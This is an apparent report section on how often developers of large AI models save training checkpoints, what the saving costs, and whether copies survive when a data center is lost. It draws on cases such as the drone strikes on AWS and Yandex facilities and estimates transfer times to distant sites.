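Costs limit how often developers save, but a large cluster can usually still save a checkpoint every few minutes to an hour. The costs come from expensive chips that may sit idle during each save, storage fast enough to take in the data, and drives to hold old checkpoints. The best argument that large developers must save rarely is based on the idle chips.

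### The case that saving is too expensive

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, described the problem with two rules of thumb when it added checkpointing to its storage test. The first is that a developer should save about 20 times between expected failures, so that a failure destroys at most about 5 percent of the work done between them. The second is that saving should take no more than 5 percent of the time.

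At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (AI chips) would have to save every 9.3 minutes and finish each save within 28 seconds. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators fails about six times as often, so it would have to save every 1.5 minutes and finish each save within 4.4 seconds. In the benchmark, a model with one trillion parameters has a 15 TB checkpoint. Writing that in 4.4 seconds requires 3.4 TB per second, and a day's saves would total more than 14,000 TB.

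If the cluster's storage were ten times slower, each save would take 44 seconds. By the Young/Daly rule, the developer should then save every 6.6 minutes instead of every 2, and would waste 22 percent of the cluster's time instead of 7. Slow storage therefore leads to less frequent saving, though the interval in this example is still short.

*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Llama 3.1 405B training run would have wasted more than 300,000 GPU-hours on saving and repeated work, even at the best interval of one save every 32 training steps, or about 2.4 minutes. At the $11.06 an hour that Google's cloud service charged for an H100, this comes to $3.3 million.

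It is also only 1.4 percent of the run's 21 million GPU-hours. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the estimate assumes a save takes 1.2 seconds. Meta's storage could write 2.4 TB in that time, less than half of the 5.7 TB calculated earlier for a full checkpoint. At that rate, a full save would take about 2.8 seconds, and the waste would be about 480,000 GPU-hours, or 2.3 percent.

Saving much less often would have wasted more compute. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated that saving every 30 minutes would have wasted 1.7 million GPU-hours. A developer who wants to cut costs therefore has a strong reason not to wait much longer than the best interval between saves.

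### How asynchronous checkpointing works

Both calculations assume that training stops until the storage system has received the whole checkpoint. Asynchronous checkpointing avoids most of that wait. A typical save works like this:

1. The optimizer finishes updating the weights at the end of a training step, so all the chips hold pieces of the same consistent state.
2. Each chip copies its piece into the main memory of its server. The weights and optimizer state do not change while the chips process the next batch and calculate gradients, so training can continue during this copy. It has to pause only if the copy is still unfinished when the next update is due.
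3. The server writes the piece from its memory to its own solid-state drives (SSDs), or straight to the cluster's shared storage, while training continues.
4. If the piece went to the server's own drives, the server can send it on to shared storage later. Many developers seem to do this for only some of their checkpoints.
5. When every piece has arrived, the checkpoint is complete. Until then, a recovery has to start from the previous one.

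The copy in step 2 can be very quick on a large cluster because many chips share the work. Llama 3.1's checkpoint is about 350 megabytes per chip. On the A100 servers that Maurya and colleagues used, each chip can send 25 gigabytes per second to main memory. At that rate, the copy would take about 14 milliseconds. Real stalls are longer because the software also has to prepare the data and coordinate thousands of servers.

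The background write takes longer, and it has to finish before the next one starts. Otherwise unfinished copies pile up until the server runs out of memory. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured the effect on one server with a 3-billion-parameter model and a 19 GB checkpoint. An ordinary save stopped training for 28.6 seconds, and an asynchronous save for 8.4 seconds. With a save every 100 steps, training ran at 89 percent of its normal speed with asynchronous saving and 70 percent without it. With a save every 10 steps, the drives could not write checkpoints fast enough, and those speeds fell to 23 and 19 percent. Asynchronous saving was worthwhile only at intervals longer than about 32 steps.

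In a four-chip test, *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) found that ordinary saves at every step made each step almost 10 times as long. Asynchronous saves made each step 7.6 to 12 times as long, because their background work competed with training for the servers' processors and memory.

These small tests exaggerate the problem for a large cluster. In the four-chip test, each chip had to save about 1.8 GB, five times as much as a chip in the Llama 3.1 run. Each training step also took only one second, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate 4.6 seconds for Llama 3.1, so there was much less time to save data in the background during each step.

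Asynchronous saving works well at the intervals developers normally use. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report on models of the physical world, compares it with synchronous saving, with a save every 30 minutes. Switching to asynchronous saves shortened training by 4 percent for the smaller model and 9 percent for the larger one. The 9 percent reduction implies that each synchronous save stopped training for about three minutes.

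Asynchronous saving also makes MLCommons' requirement for 100,000 accelerators much easier to meet. The 15 TB can take the full 1.5 minutes until the next save to reach storage, instead of 4.4 seconds. This lowers the bandwidth needed from 3.4 TB per second to about 170 GB per second.

### How much bandwidth real training runs use

Large clusters already save at speeds like that. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analyzed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 chips, in 18 clusters at AI cloud providers. The checkpoints moved to shared storage at 50 to 200 GB per second, and the speed had no clear link to model size.

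Lockwood works for VAST Data, which made the storage systems in these clusters. He could see the files arriving but not the training itself, so he inferred the models' sizes. He used a statistical method to group the checkpoints into runs, estimated a typical checkpoint size for each run, and assumed 14 bytes per parameter. His estimates ranged from 45 billion to more than one trillion parameters, and he thinks they could be off by about 15 percent in either direction.

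In one run, the developer of a model with about 800 billion parameters saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes. Each checkpoint was about 11 TB and took a median of 3.6 minutes to write, at 52 GB per second. The storage system was receiving checkpoints only 9 percent of the time, and the share was below 10 percent in almost all of the 40 runs. Bandwidth was probably not the reason for the 40-minute interval, because the developer could have saved every four minutes without buying faster equipment if nothing else needed the storage.

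Lockwood infers that these developers also saved more often to the servers' own drives, though he had no data from the servers. Most failures leave those drives intact. In Meta's run, only about 5 percent of failures took out a whole server, so a developer needs shared storage mainly for the rare cases when the local copy is gone.

The company sells storage and so has an interest in how much its customers think they need, but its analysis concludes that they need less bandwidth than vendors usually recommend. *LLM training in practice* (2025), Lockwood's abstract on the same data, puts the requirement at a few hundred gigabytes per second even for trillion-parameter models. The larger weakness is the sample, which leaves out clusters that use other companies' storage and does not identify the developers.

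Lockwood gives a formula for the storage speed that a run needs:

bandwidth = checkpoint size / (save interval × share of the interval spent writing)

His example is Llama 3.1 405B. He takes 150 minutes as the average time between interruptions and sets the save interval at a tenth of that, 15 minutes. He allows 10 percent of the interval for writing, which is 90 seconds. At 14 bytes per parameter the checkpoint is 5.67 TB, so the run needs

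5.67 TB / (900 seconds × 0.10) = 63 GB per second

Meta's storage could write more than 30 times as fast. The next table applies the formula to larger checkpoints, again with 10 percent of the time spent writing.

| Checkpoint | Save every 5 minutes | Save every 15 minutes | Save every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 TB (405 billion parameters) | 190 GB/s | 63 GB/s | 16 GB/s |
| 14 TB (1 trillion) | 470 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 39 GB/s |
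| 39 TB (2.8 trillion) | 1,300 GB/s | 430 GB/s | 110 GB/s |
| 140 TB (10 trillion) | 4,700 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s | 390 GB/s |

Bandwidth could become a real constraint for the largest models. To save 140 TB every 5 minutes and finish each write within 10 percent of that interval, a developer would need more than twice the speed of Meta's storage. But the 10 percent share is only a convenient target. A developer that saved the same 140 TB every 30 minutes and took 15 minutes to write it would need about 160 GB per second.

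Slower writing increases the progress lost in a failure. A checkpoint captures the run as it stood when the save began, but it can't be used until the write finishes. If a developer starts a save every T minutes and each takes w minutes to write, the newest complete copy is between w and T + w minutes old. In the 800-billion-parameter run, it was between about 4 and 44 minutes old. With a 30-minute interval and a 15-minute write, it would be between 15 and 45 minutes old.

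Storage systems also tend to run below their rated speed. The system in the 504-chip Solar Open cluster could in theory write 250 GB per second, but it averaged 40 GB per second during saves. *From Detection to Recovery* attributes this to queues that formed when dozens of servers sent their data at once. The average write request took two seconds, including 1.9 seconds of waiting. Each save still took only 18 to 32 seconds.

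### Systems that make saving cheaper

Researchers have developed several ways to further reduce the time that saving takes. DataStates-LLM speeds up the ordinary asynchronous save by copying the state to main memory during the part of each step when the weights do not change, and by starting to write large blocks of numbers to storage without first converting them to another format. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard method in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, took 3.9 seconds to prepare one chip's data and 16.1 seconds to write it. DataStates-LLM took 0.02 seconds and 3.8 seconds.

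Maurya and colleagues tested the system on models with up to 70 billion parameters and on up to 256 A100 chips. In one 50-step test, a training run using the system saved every 2 steps and finished in 195 seconds. A run using TorchSnapshot, an earlier asynchronous system, took 208 seconds even though it saved only every 10 steps.

GoCkpt shortens the stall by spreading the copy to main memory over several steps, which makes it worthwhile to save more often. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with about one billion parameters on a single chip and made the run crash every 10 minutes. With DeepSpeed's standard method, a save stopped training for up to 37 seconds, and the best interval between saves was 472 steps. The fastest version of GoCkpt reduced the stall to less than 0.2 seconds and the best interval to 32 steps. The run also processed almost twice as much text per second.

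Much of that gain came from replacing a slow method. GoCkpt's largest test trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four H100s. Training was 23 to 51 percent faster than with PyTorch's own asynchronous saves, but only 1 to 2 percent faster than with a conventional asynchronous system that the researchers had tuned carefully.

Checkmate makes checkpoints without giving the training chips any extra work. Replicas of a model already exchange gradients over the network at every step, so Checkmate has the network switches send an extra copy of the combined gradients to a separate group of servers with ordinary processors. These servers hold their own copy of the weights and optimizer state and apply the same update, so they have a new checkpoint after every step.

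Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Checkmate with 12 training servers, four additional servers and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and found almost no slowdown. For a run like Llama 3.1's, they estimate that 128 additional servers would cut wasted GPU-hours from over 300,000 to about 4,400. At their price of $1.28 an hour each, those servers would cost about $210,000. But nobody has tried the design at that scale, and it would need changes for common training setups in which each chip holds only part of a replica's weights and optimizer state.

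LayerCheck, by contrast, saves less data by storing only the layers that have changed enough. Sun and colleagues tested it on one server with eight chips. For a model with 7 billion parameters, saving a full checkpoint at every step would have produced 180 TB in one pass through the training data, while LayerCheck wrote 1.2 TB. Training still took 12 to 20 percent longer than with no saving, depending on the model.

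All of these tests were much smaller than a leading training run. Many also involved saves at every step or every few steps, where a faster method helps most. It helps little at longer intervals. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, asynchronous saves every 1,000 steps slowed training by at most 1.3 percent. The newer systems would mainly help developers who want to save every few seconds.

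### The cost of keeping old checkpoints

Demand from AI data centers has doubled the prices of both SSDs and hard drives, according to Shanklin (2026) in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. Sozinov reports in *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year* that the contract prices of some SSDs have quadrupled. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $22,600 for a 30 TB SSD, or about $750 per terabyte. At the ratio in the title, hard drives cost about $40 per terabyte.

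A 90-day run that saves every 30 minutes produces 4,320 checkpoints. The developer could keep all of them, or keep only 137, with 48 from the last day and one from each of the 89 days before. The table compares the price of the drives with the price of the computing for two invented runs.

| | 1 trillion parameters, 16,384 chips | 10 trillion parameters, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one checkpoint | 14 TB | 140 TB |
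| All 4,320 checkpoints | 60 PB | 605 PB |
| Drives for all of them, SSD | $45 million | $450 million |
| Drives for all of them, hard drive | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| Drives for the thinned set, SSD | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| Drives for the thinned set, hard drive | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Computing at $11.06 per GPU-hour | $390 million | $2.4 billion |
| Computing at a quarter of that price | $98 million | $600 million |

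Keeping everything on SSDs would be expensive. For the smaller run, the drives would cost 12 percent as much as the computing at the cloud's list price, or 46 percent as much if the developer paid a quarter of that price. The thinned set would cost 0.4 to 2.4 percent as much as the computing, even on SSDs. These figures exclude the servers that hold the drives, electricity and duplicate copies, which could easily double the cost, but the developer can erase and reuse the drives after the run.

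A developer can reduce storage costs by deleting old checkpoints instead of saving less often. To resume after losing a cluster, the developer needs space for only two checkpoints, the newest complete copy and its replacement while it arrives. For the 10-trillion-parameter model, that is 280 TB, or about $210,000 of SSDs. Older checkpoints are useful if the newest one contains numerical errors, or if training becomes unstable and the developer wants to go back and change something. Keeping one checkpoint per day would often be enough for that.

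The Solar Open developers seem to have kept most of their checkpoints. The data on their storage system grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, while the 523 checkpoints they saved totaled about 680 TB. If nearly all the growth came from checkpoints, they kept around three-quarters of them. The system was still less than half full.

Frequent saving can also wear out SSDs, which can be written to only a limited number of times. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, saving the 3-billion-parameter model every 100 steps wrote 18 to 23 TB per day to a single 7.68 TB drive. The manufacturer rates that drive for one full write per day over five years, so this was two to three times the rated amount. A large cluster spreads the load over many more drives. Saving 14 TB every 15 minutes writes about 1,300 TB per day, but if a cluster with 16,384 chips has around 2,000 servers with four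 drives each, every drive would receive less than 0.2 TB per day.

### Which developers the costs constrain

For a developer with tens of thousands of chips, idle chips and repeated work cost far more than storage, so the developer can justify buying enough bandwidth to save every few minutes, at least to storage in the same building. But for a model with around ten trillion parameters, saving much more often than every 15 minutes could require faster storage than Meta's, unless the developer let each save take longer.

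Developers with smaller clusters have fewer failures, so they have less reason to save often. The Solar Open developers saved only about a third as often as the Young/Daly rule recommends. Saving took up just 0.2 percent of the time for most of their run, so cost does not explain the difference.

Restarting after failures can take more time than saving does. Reflection trained its Beam model for about three weeks on 6,144 chips and had to recover from failures 103 times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, and the cluster needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95 percent of its normal speed. The company estimates that a typical restart set training back by about an hour in total. Near the end of the run, it made several fixes, including better fault detection and a change to the save interval. The share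 of time spent on training that counted toward the final model rose from 73 to 92 percent.

Storage costs affect small teams most directly, and can influence where they save as well as how often. *FlashNext-RL* describes a team that wrote its 923 GB checkpoint to the training server's own drives instead of the shared file system. A save took about 70 seconds, and the team accepted that it would lose the checkpoint if it had to replace the server. Such a copy is quick enough to make often, but it would not survive a strike on the building. A developer who also wants a distant copy has to pay for a second set of drives and for moving the data there.

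## Which copies survive when a whole site is lost?

After a strike destroys a training site, the developer can rely only on a copy kept far away. Copies inside the cluster handle nearly all ordinary failures, but the strike would destroy them along with the chips. A copy in another building in the same region might survive, but in 2026 drones disabled several of one company's data centers in quick succession, first in the Gulf and later in Russia, and both times some customers permanently lost data.

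### From the chip to another region

While a model trains, its newest state is in the chips' memory, whose contents are lost when the power goes off and usually when the training program crashes.

The nearest place for a copy is the main memory of the same server, where asynchronous checkpointing puts the state first. The copy can survive a crash of the training program because the server keeps running. It takes up little room on a large cluster. Split across about 2,000 servers, Llama 3.1's 5.7 TB checkpoint comes to less than 3 GB per server, and AI servers typically have hundreds of gigabytes of main memory. But main memory needs power, so the copy is lost if the server fails.

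A copy on the server's own drives stays intact without power. If the server breaks down, an engineer can sometimes get the data back by repairing the machine or moving its drives to another one, but training would have to wait.

To avoid that wait, a developer can put a second copy in another server's memory. If one server breaks down, its replacement fetches the surviving copy over the cluster's fast internal network. The servers in a rack, or cabinet, can all go down together if the rack's power supply, cooling or network switch fails, so the second copy is safer in a different rack.

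The cluster's shared storage runs on separate machines, so a copy there can survive the loss of many training servers. Engineers often call this "remote storage" because the training servers reach it over a network, but it may be in the next room. Some cloud storage services spread each file over several buildings in a region, which protects against the loss of one building, but only a copy in another region protects against the loss of all of them.

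The table shows which copies survive each kind of failure. It assumes that a power cut also stops the backup generators.

| Where the copy is | Training program crashes | Server fails | Rack fails | Site loses power | Site destroyed | All sites in the region destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same server, memory | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Same server, drives | Yes | Sometimes | After repair | When power returns | No | No |
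| Another server's memory, same rack | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Another server's memory, different rack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared storage at the site | Yes | Yes | Yes | When power returns | No | No |
| Another site in the region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distant region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How TierCheck combines three kinds of copy

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps copies in three of these places: the server's own memory, a neighboring server's memory, and storage outside the training servers. After a failure, the system restores each piece of the model from the nearest surviving copy.

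The neighboring server is in the same rack because copying to another rack would be slower, and the researchers consider rack failures too rare to justify slower copying. Single chips and servers fail far more often. In the Llama 3.1 run, chip failures alone caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions. If a rack does fail, TierCheck recovers from the outside storage.

Sending the full state to every tier every few steps would overload the network, so TierCheck saves two kinds of data. It saves a base checkpoint, which contains the full state, at long intervals, such as every 100 steps. For each step in between, it saves a differential checkpoint, which contains only that step's gradients in compressed form. For large blocks of weights, it keeps roughly the largest 1 percent of the gradients and stores each as a 2-byte number with a 4-byte index for its position. That takes about 0.06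 bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for a full checkpoint, so a model with one trillion parameters would need about 60 GB per step instead of 14 TB.

TierCheck restores the model by loading a base checkpoint and running the saved gradients through the optimizer in their original order, which repeats the updates without processing the text again. The restored state differs slightly from the lost one, partly because of the compression. Han and colleagues found that this did not make the model less accurate, but they tested this on a model with only 124 million parameters.

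All the chips have to restart from the same step, so the software finds the newest available version of each chip's piece of the model and restarts every chip from the step at which the oldest of these was saved.

Suppose a training step takes 20 seconds and TierCheck took base checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 5,100. Training fails at step 5,110. The older base checkpoint is in all three tiers, but the newer one is complete only in each server's own memory.

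- **The program crashes.** TierCheck loads the newer base from each server's memory, applies ten differential checkpoints and resumes at step 5,110.
- **A server fails.** The newest complete base for that server's piece is the one from step 5,000, in its neighbor's memory. The system has to apply 110 differential checkpoints instead of ten, so recovery takes longer, but training still resumes at about step 5,110.
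- **A rack fails.** Both memory copies of the rack's pieces are gone. The outside storage has the base from step 5,000 and whichever differential checkpoints arrived in time. If they run to step 5,090, the job has to repeat 20 steps, or about 7 minutes of training.
- **A strike destroys the site.** If the outside storage was on the site, nothing is left. If it was far away, the developer can resume from step 5,090, as after the rack failure, once other chips are available.

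The older base is still there in this example because TierCheck keeps it in memory until every piece of the next one has reached outside storage. If each server deleted its old copy as soon as it had a newer one, a failure could leave pieces from different steps and no complete version. TierCheck also marks each checkpoint in outside storage once all its pieces have arrived, and during recovery it ignores any checkpoint without that mark.

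If a failure destroys every copy of the newest base checkpoint before its upload finishes, the system goes back to the last one that was fully uploaded. Han and colleagues call such failures exceedingly rare, because the whole cluster would have to fail during the short time an upload takes. That is reasonable for accidents when the storage is nearby. If the storage were at a distant site, uploads could take up much of the time between base checkpoints, and an attack would quite likely interrupt one.

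The tests of TierCheck used 16 chips in four servers and models of up to 40 billion parameters. TierCheck recovered 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as earlier systems after a software failure, 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast after a server failure and 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast after a rack failure. The outside storage was a file system connected to the cluster by a fast network, so the results do not show how well TierCheck would work with a distant copy.

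### Rebuilding from the servers that still run

Some systems can recover from a failure without loading a checkpoint. In Meta's system for 100,000 chips, a repaired group of chips copies the current state from a healthy group.

This works only if another group has everything the failed one had. To save memory, many developers use a technique called ZeRO, which divides the optimizer state among the replicas of the model. In its mildest form, each replica still has all the weights, but only a share of the running averages and high-precision copies. If a server fails, the only live copy of its share is lost. To recover it, the developer needs either a checkpoint or a duplicate deliberately kept in another server's memory, like those that ByteDance's servers exchange at every step.

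CheckFree, another research system, avoids both checkpoints and duplicates. If it loses a group of layers, it replaces them with an average of the neighboring groups. This average only approximates the lost layers, so further training has to correct the error.

Han and colleagues compared how well such systems would recover from the loss of a whole rack. They concluded that neither CheckFree nor Gemini, a checkpointing system unrelated to Google's model of that name, could recover. Gemini would fail because it keeps its duplicates in the memory of neighboring servers. Meta's system would have to fetch a checkpoint from outside storage, which the researchers call extremely costly. These ratings are the researchers' own and depend on how each system arranges its copies. If a developer put the duplicates in different racks, training could recover from the loss of one rack.

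Duplicates protect well against breakdowns because two particular servers rarely break down at the same time. In a run like Llama 3.1's, the roughly 2,000 servers could work in pairs, each holding a copy of its partner's state. About 5 percent of Meta's 419 failures in 54 days, or 21, took out a whole server. If restoring the second copy takes 10 minutes, the chance that the partner also fails in that time is about one in 760,000. About one such run in 36,000 would lose both copies of a server's state.

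That calculation treats breakdowns as independent. A missile that destroys the building destroys both servers at once, along with any other copies in the building. The extra servers in the Checkmate design would not help either, since they connect to the cluster's own network switches. A smaller strike might leave some copies intact. The largest training sites have several buildings, so the storage could survive if the attacker hit only the halls with the chips. A developer cannot count on that, though, because an attacker who wanted to erase training progress would presumably aim at the storage too.

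### A fire in Daejeon

In September 2025 a battery fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, an online file store that held about 858 TB of civil servants' work files. Officials said that most of the center's other systems had backups, but that G-Drive had none outside the building because it was too big.

G-Drive was about as large as six checkpoints of a model with ten trillion parameters. At the late-2026 price of about $40 per terabyte, the hard drives for a second copy would cost about $34,000. The machines to run them and the network link would add to that, but size alone does not explain why a national government had no copy. An AI developer could lose its checkpoints the same way if it never got around to making affordable copies elsewhere.

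### Two zones lost in the Gulf

To guard against the loss of a building, cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. They keep the zones separate so that a breakdown in one does not spread to the others. *Зоны доступности*, a guide from the Russian provider Yandex Cloud, advises customers to run their applications in several zones at once to make data loss much less likely. It also notes that some resources, such as a virtual machine's disk, belong to a single zone. A customer who kept a checkpoint only on such a disk could lose it if the zone were destroyed.

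This protection failed in March 2026, when Iranian drones attacked Amazon's cloud company, AWS. According to the company's public incident log (AWS, 2026), a strike on a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) started a fire in one of the region's three zones on the afternoon of March 1, local time. Firefighters shut off both the main power and the generators, which would have erased any checkpoint held in memory there, even on undamaged servers.

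AWS's main storage service, S3, spreads data over the region and can withstand the total loss of one zone. With one zone down, S3 kept working normally for about 17 hours, and AWS advised customers to move to the other two zones. Then a second zone lost power, and S3 began to fail.

A simple example shows why losing a second zone is much worse than losing the first. Suppose a storage service splits a file into two halves, A and B, calculates their sum, A + B, and stores each of the three pieces in a different zone. If one zone is lost, the service can rebuild the file from the other two pieces. For example, it can recover A by subtracting B from A + B. After a second loss, the one remaining piece isn't enough to rebuild the file. Real systems use more pieces and more complicated sums, but each has a limit on how many pieces it can lose.

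AWS engineers changed the S3 software to cope with the damage, and by March 3 customers could save new files and read them back. Full access to older files still depended on repairing the buildings. The damage had also disrupted the website and command-line tools that customers needed to manage and move their data. A developer preparing for a strike would therefore need not only a checkpoint at a second site, but also training software, training data and any encryption keys that remain usable without the first site.

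AWS soon stopped recommending other zones in the UAE and urged customers to restore their backups elsewhere, ideally in Europe. Customers who already had copies in other regions were in a much better position. MongoDB, which runs many of its customers' databases on AWS, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that customers with databases spread over several regions might see little or no effect.

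In Bahrain, customers had some warning. On March 2 a drone exploded near an AWS data center there and disabled one zone. The other zones kept running, and AWS urged customers to copy their data to another region. By March 26, according to MongoDB, its customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain. By April 1 the databases had stopped working, and customers could not move them or restore them from backups in the region. AWS says it lost a second zone in April. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, attributes that loss to another Iranian strike.

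A checkpoint stored across the zones in Bahrain would have survived the first strike and been lost after the second. The developer would have had a few weeks to move it. During a war, a developer might move a checkpoint in time, but a surprise attack on every zone at once would leave no time to do so.

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover any of the data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. It said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand." AWS lost a whole region of several data centers as well as the UAE zone, as Haranas (2026) also reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Some accounts, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian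 Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, understate the loss by describing it as data held in two facilities.

Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, from backups or by copying out data they could still reach. AWS did not publish how many customers lost data permanently, or how much they lost.

AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones in September. A checkpoint stored there might have survived, but the developer would already have waited half a year for it. Leading training runs last months at most, so repeating the lost training from an older copy would nearly always have been quicker than waiting.

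### Three Yandex sites in four days

In the Gulf, AWS customers could recover if they had copies outside the two damaged regions. Distance gave less protection at the Russian internet company Yandex. Ukrainian drones hit its data center in Sasovo on October 8, 2026, another in Kaluga the next day, and a third in Vladimir on October 11, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). The sites are roughly 200 to 400 kilometers apart, so a copy at one would have counted as off-site protection against a fire or flood at another, but Ukrainian drones could reach all three.

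Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers, but not three at once. Ukraine later hit a data center of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, in Balakovo and one in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte. Whether an off-site copy is safe therefore depends on the attacker. A second building across town may be enough if the attacker can carry out only one strike, but a developer facing a country that can send drones deep into Russia for weeks would need copies in more places, in better-defended places or in places the attacker did not know about.

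Yandex eventually restored 97.16 percent of the data that customers had stored in its cloud. It said the other 2.84 percent was gone because equipment was critically damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to a company statement covered in Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. These are Yandex's own figures, and it has an interest in blaming customers for not making backups, but AWS also found that backups determined whether data survived.

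Yandex has since turned backups on by default and opened new availability zones at secret locations. A checkpoint's location is much easier to keep secret than a training cluster's, because a 140 TB checkpoint fits on a few drives in an ordinary server, while a cluster large enough to train the model needs a very large building and a lot of power.

A developer can also keep copies abroad, if its government allows it. Ukraine stores critical data on servers in allied European countries, which has limited the damage from Russian strikes. Russia requires companies to keep data at home, and Fortune calls this a major reason Ukrainian strikes caused so much disruption. A government that treated a leading AI model as a state secret might impose a similar rule on its checkpoints. Such a rule would matter less in a country with many well-defended sites.

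### Did any training progress disappear?

The Yandex strikes are the closest example to the destruction of a training cluster, because the Sasovo site housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which drew on interviews with computing specialists, concluded that fire and smoke had probably done serious damage to all three. Soot could have reached the electronics because the cooling systems draw in outside air. Cleaning the machines might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years.

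Yandex contradicted this 11 days later, saying that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company knows more about the condition of its machines than the outside specialists do, but it has good reason to play down the damage, and nobody has independently confirmed its account. If it is right, a strike on a data center can leave the computers inside intact, and copies on their drives might survive too.

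The machines were still offline 18 days after the first strike, when Yandex made its October 26 announcement. The company said it would use them again to train language models. Yandex has not disclosed whether a training run was under way when the drones hit, or where it kept its checkpoints. Neither the company nor the press coverage of the strikes mentions a lost model or lost training progress. The 2.84 percent of customer data that Yandex could not restore may include other companies' models, but Yandex has not published a breakdown.

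Even a complete loss at Yandex would not have affected a leading model. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's older A100 chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind American and Chinese AI.

The other sites provide even less evidence about training runs. Amazon's Gulf regions mainly offered general cloud services. The services that failed there included SageMaker, which customers can use to train models. Some smaller training jobs may therefore have stopped or lost their checkpoints, but AWS recorded no such case. Sberbank's data center in Balakovo was still under construction. No attack in any war is publicly known to have destroyed the training run of a leading AI model.

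## How fast, and at what cost, can a checkpoint be copied to a distant site?

With a fast network link, a developer can copy even a very large checkpoint to another region in minutes or hours, for much less than it costs to run the cluster during that time. A 14 TB checkpoint, enough for a model with one trillion parameters, takes about 19 minutes to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and costs roughly $280 at typical cloud prices. Security is the harder problem, because a system that regularly sends complete copies of the model off-site is an attractive target for thieves.

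### From a local save to a finished copy

A distant copy starts as an ordinary asynchronous checkpoint and then goes through a few more steps:

1. The servers hold a complete snapshot from a single training step, in memory or on drives, while training continues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a "mutation fence" that stops the optimizer from changing any numbers until the software has finished copying them.
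2. Many servers encrypt their pieces and send them at the same time.
3. The distant site calculates a checksum for each piece, a short code that would almost certainly be different if any of the data had changed on the way. It compares this with the sender's checksum and asks again for any damaged piece.
4. When every piece has arrived intact, the software marks the copy as complete. Only then can it delete the previous one.

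TierCheck, which keeps copies in several places, does the last step in two parts. Each training process uploads its piece of the checkpoint, then a small file confirming that it has finished. One process then checks all the confirmations and publishes a final marker. Han and colleagues use this method because cloud storage services cannot make a whole folder of files appear in a single action.

Sending pieces in parallel matters more over long distances because acknowledgments take longer to return. A sender can send only a limited amount of data before it must wait for the receiver to acknowledge some of it. With a limit of 64 MB and a 145-millisecond wait for each acknowledgment, one connection can carry at most about 3.5 Gb/s, however fast the cable is. About 30 such connections would fill a 100 Gb/s link.

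A developer could also make training wait after every step until the distant site confirms that it has the new state. A strike would then erase at most one step. The distance itself would hardly slow training. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other developers, gives example delays of 43 to 145 milliseconds for clusters in Ohio, Virginia and Frankfurt, less than 1% of a 20-second training step.

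The amount of data is the obstacle. Sending 14 TB at 100 Gb/s after each 20-second step would add 19 minutes to the step, so training would take 57 times as long. Sending the same data in 20 seconds would require a link of 5.6 terabits per second (Tb/s). If the copying happens in the background, a slower link only makes the distant copies older and less frequent.

### Transfer times and real links

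A byte is eight bits, so

transfer time = checkpoint size in bytes × 8 / link speed in bits per second

| Checkpoint | At 10 Gb/s | At 100 Gb/s | At 1 Tb/s | Speed needed for one copy an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 TB (405 billion parameters) | 1.3 hours | 8 minutes | 46 seconds | 13 Gb/s |
| 14 TB (1 trillion) | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 Gb/s |
| 39 TB (2.8 trillion) | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes | 5 minutes | 87 Gb/s |
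| 140 TB (10 trillion) | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 311 Gb/s |

These times assume that no other traffic uses the link and that it runs at full speed. In practice, a developer would want spare capacity, perhaps 40 Gb/s where the table gives 31.

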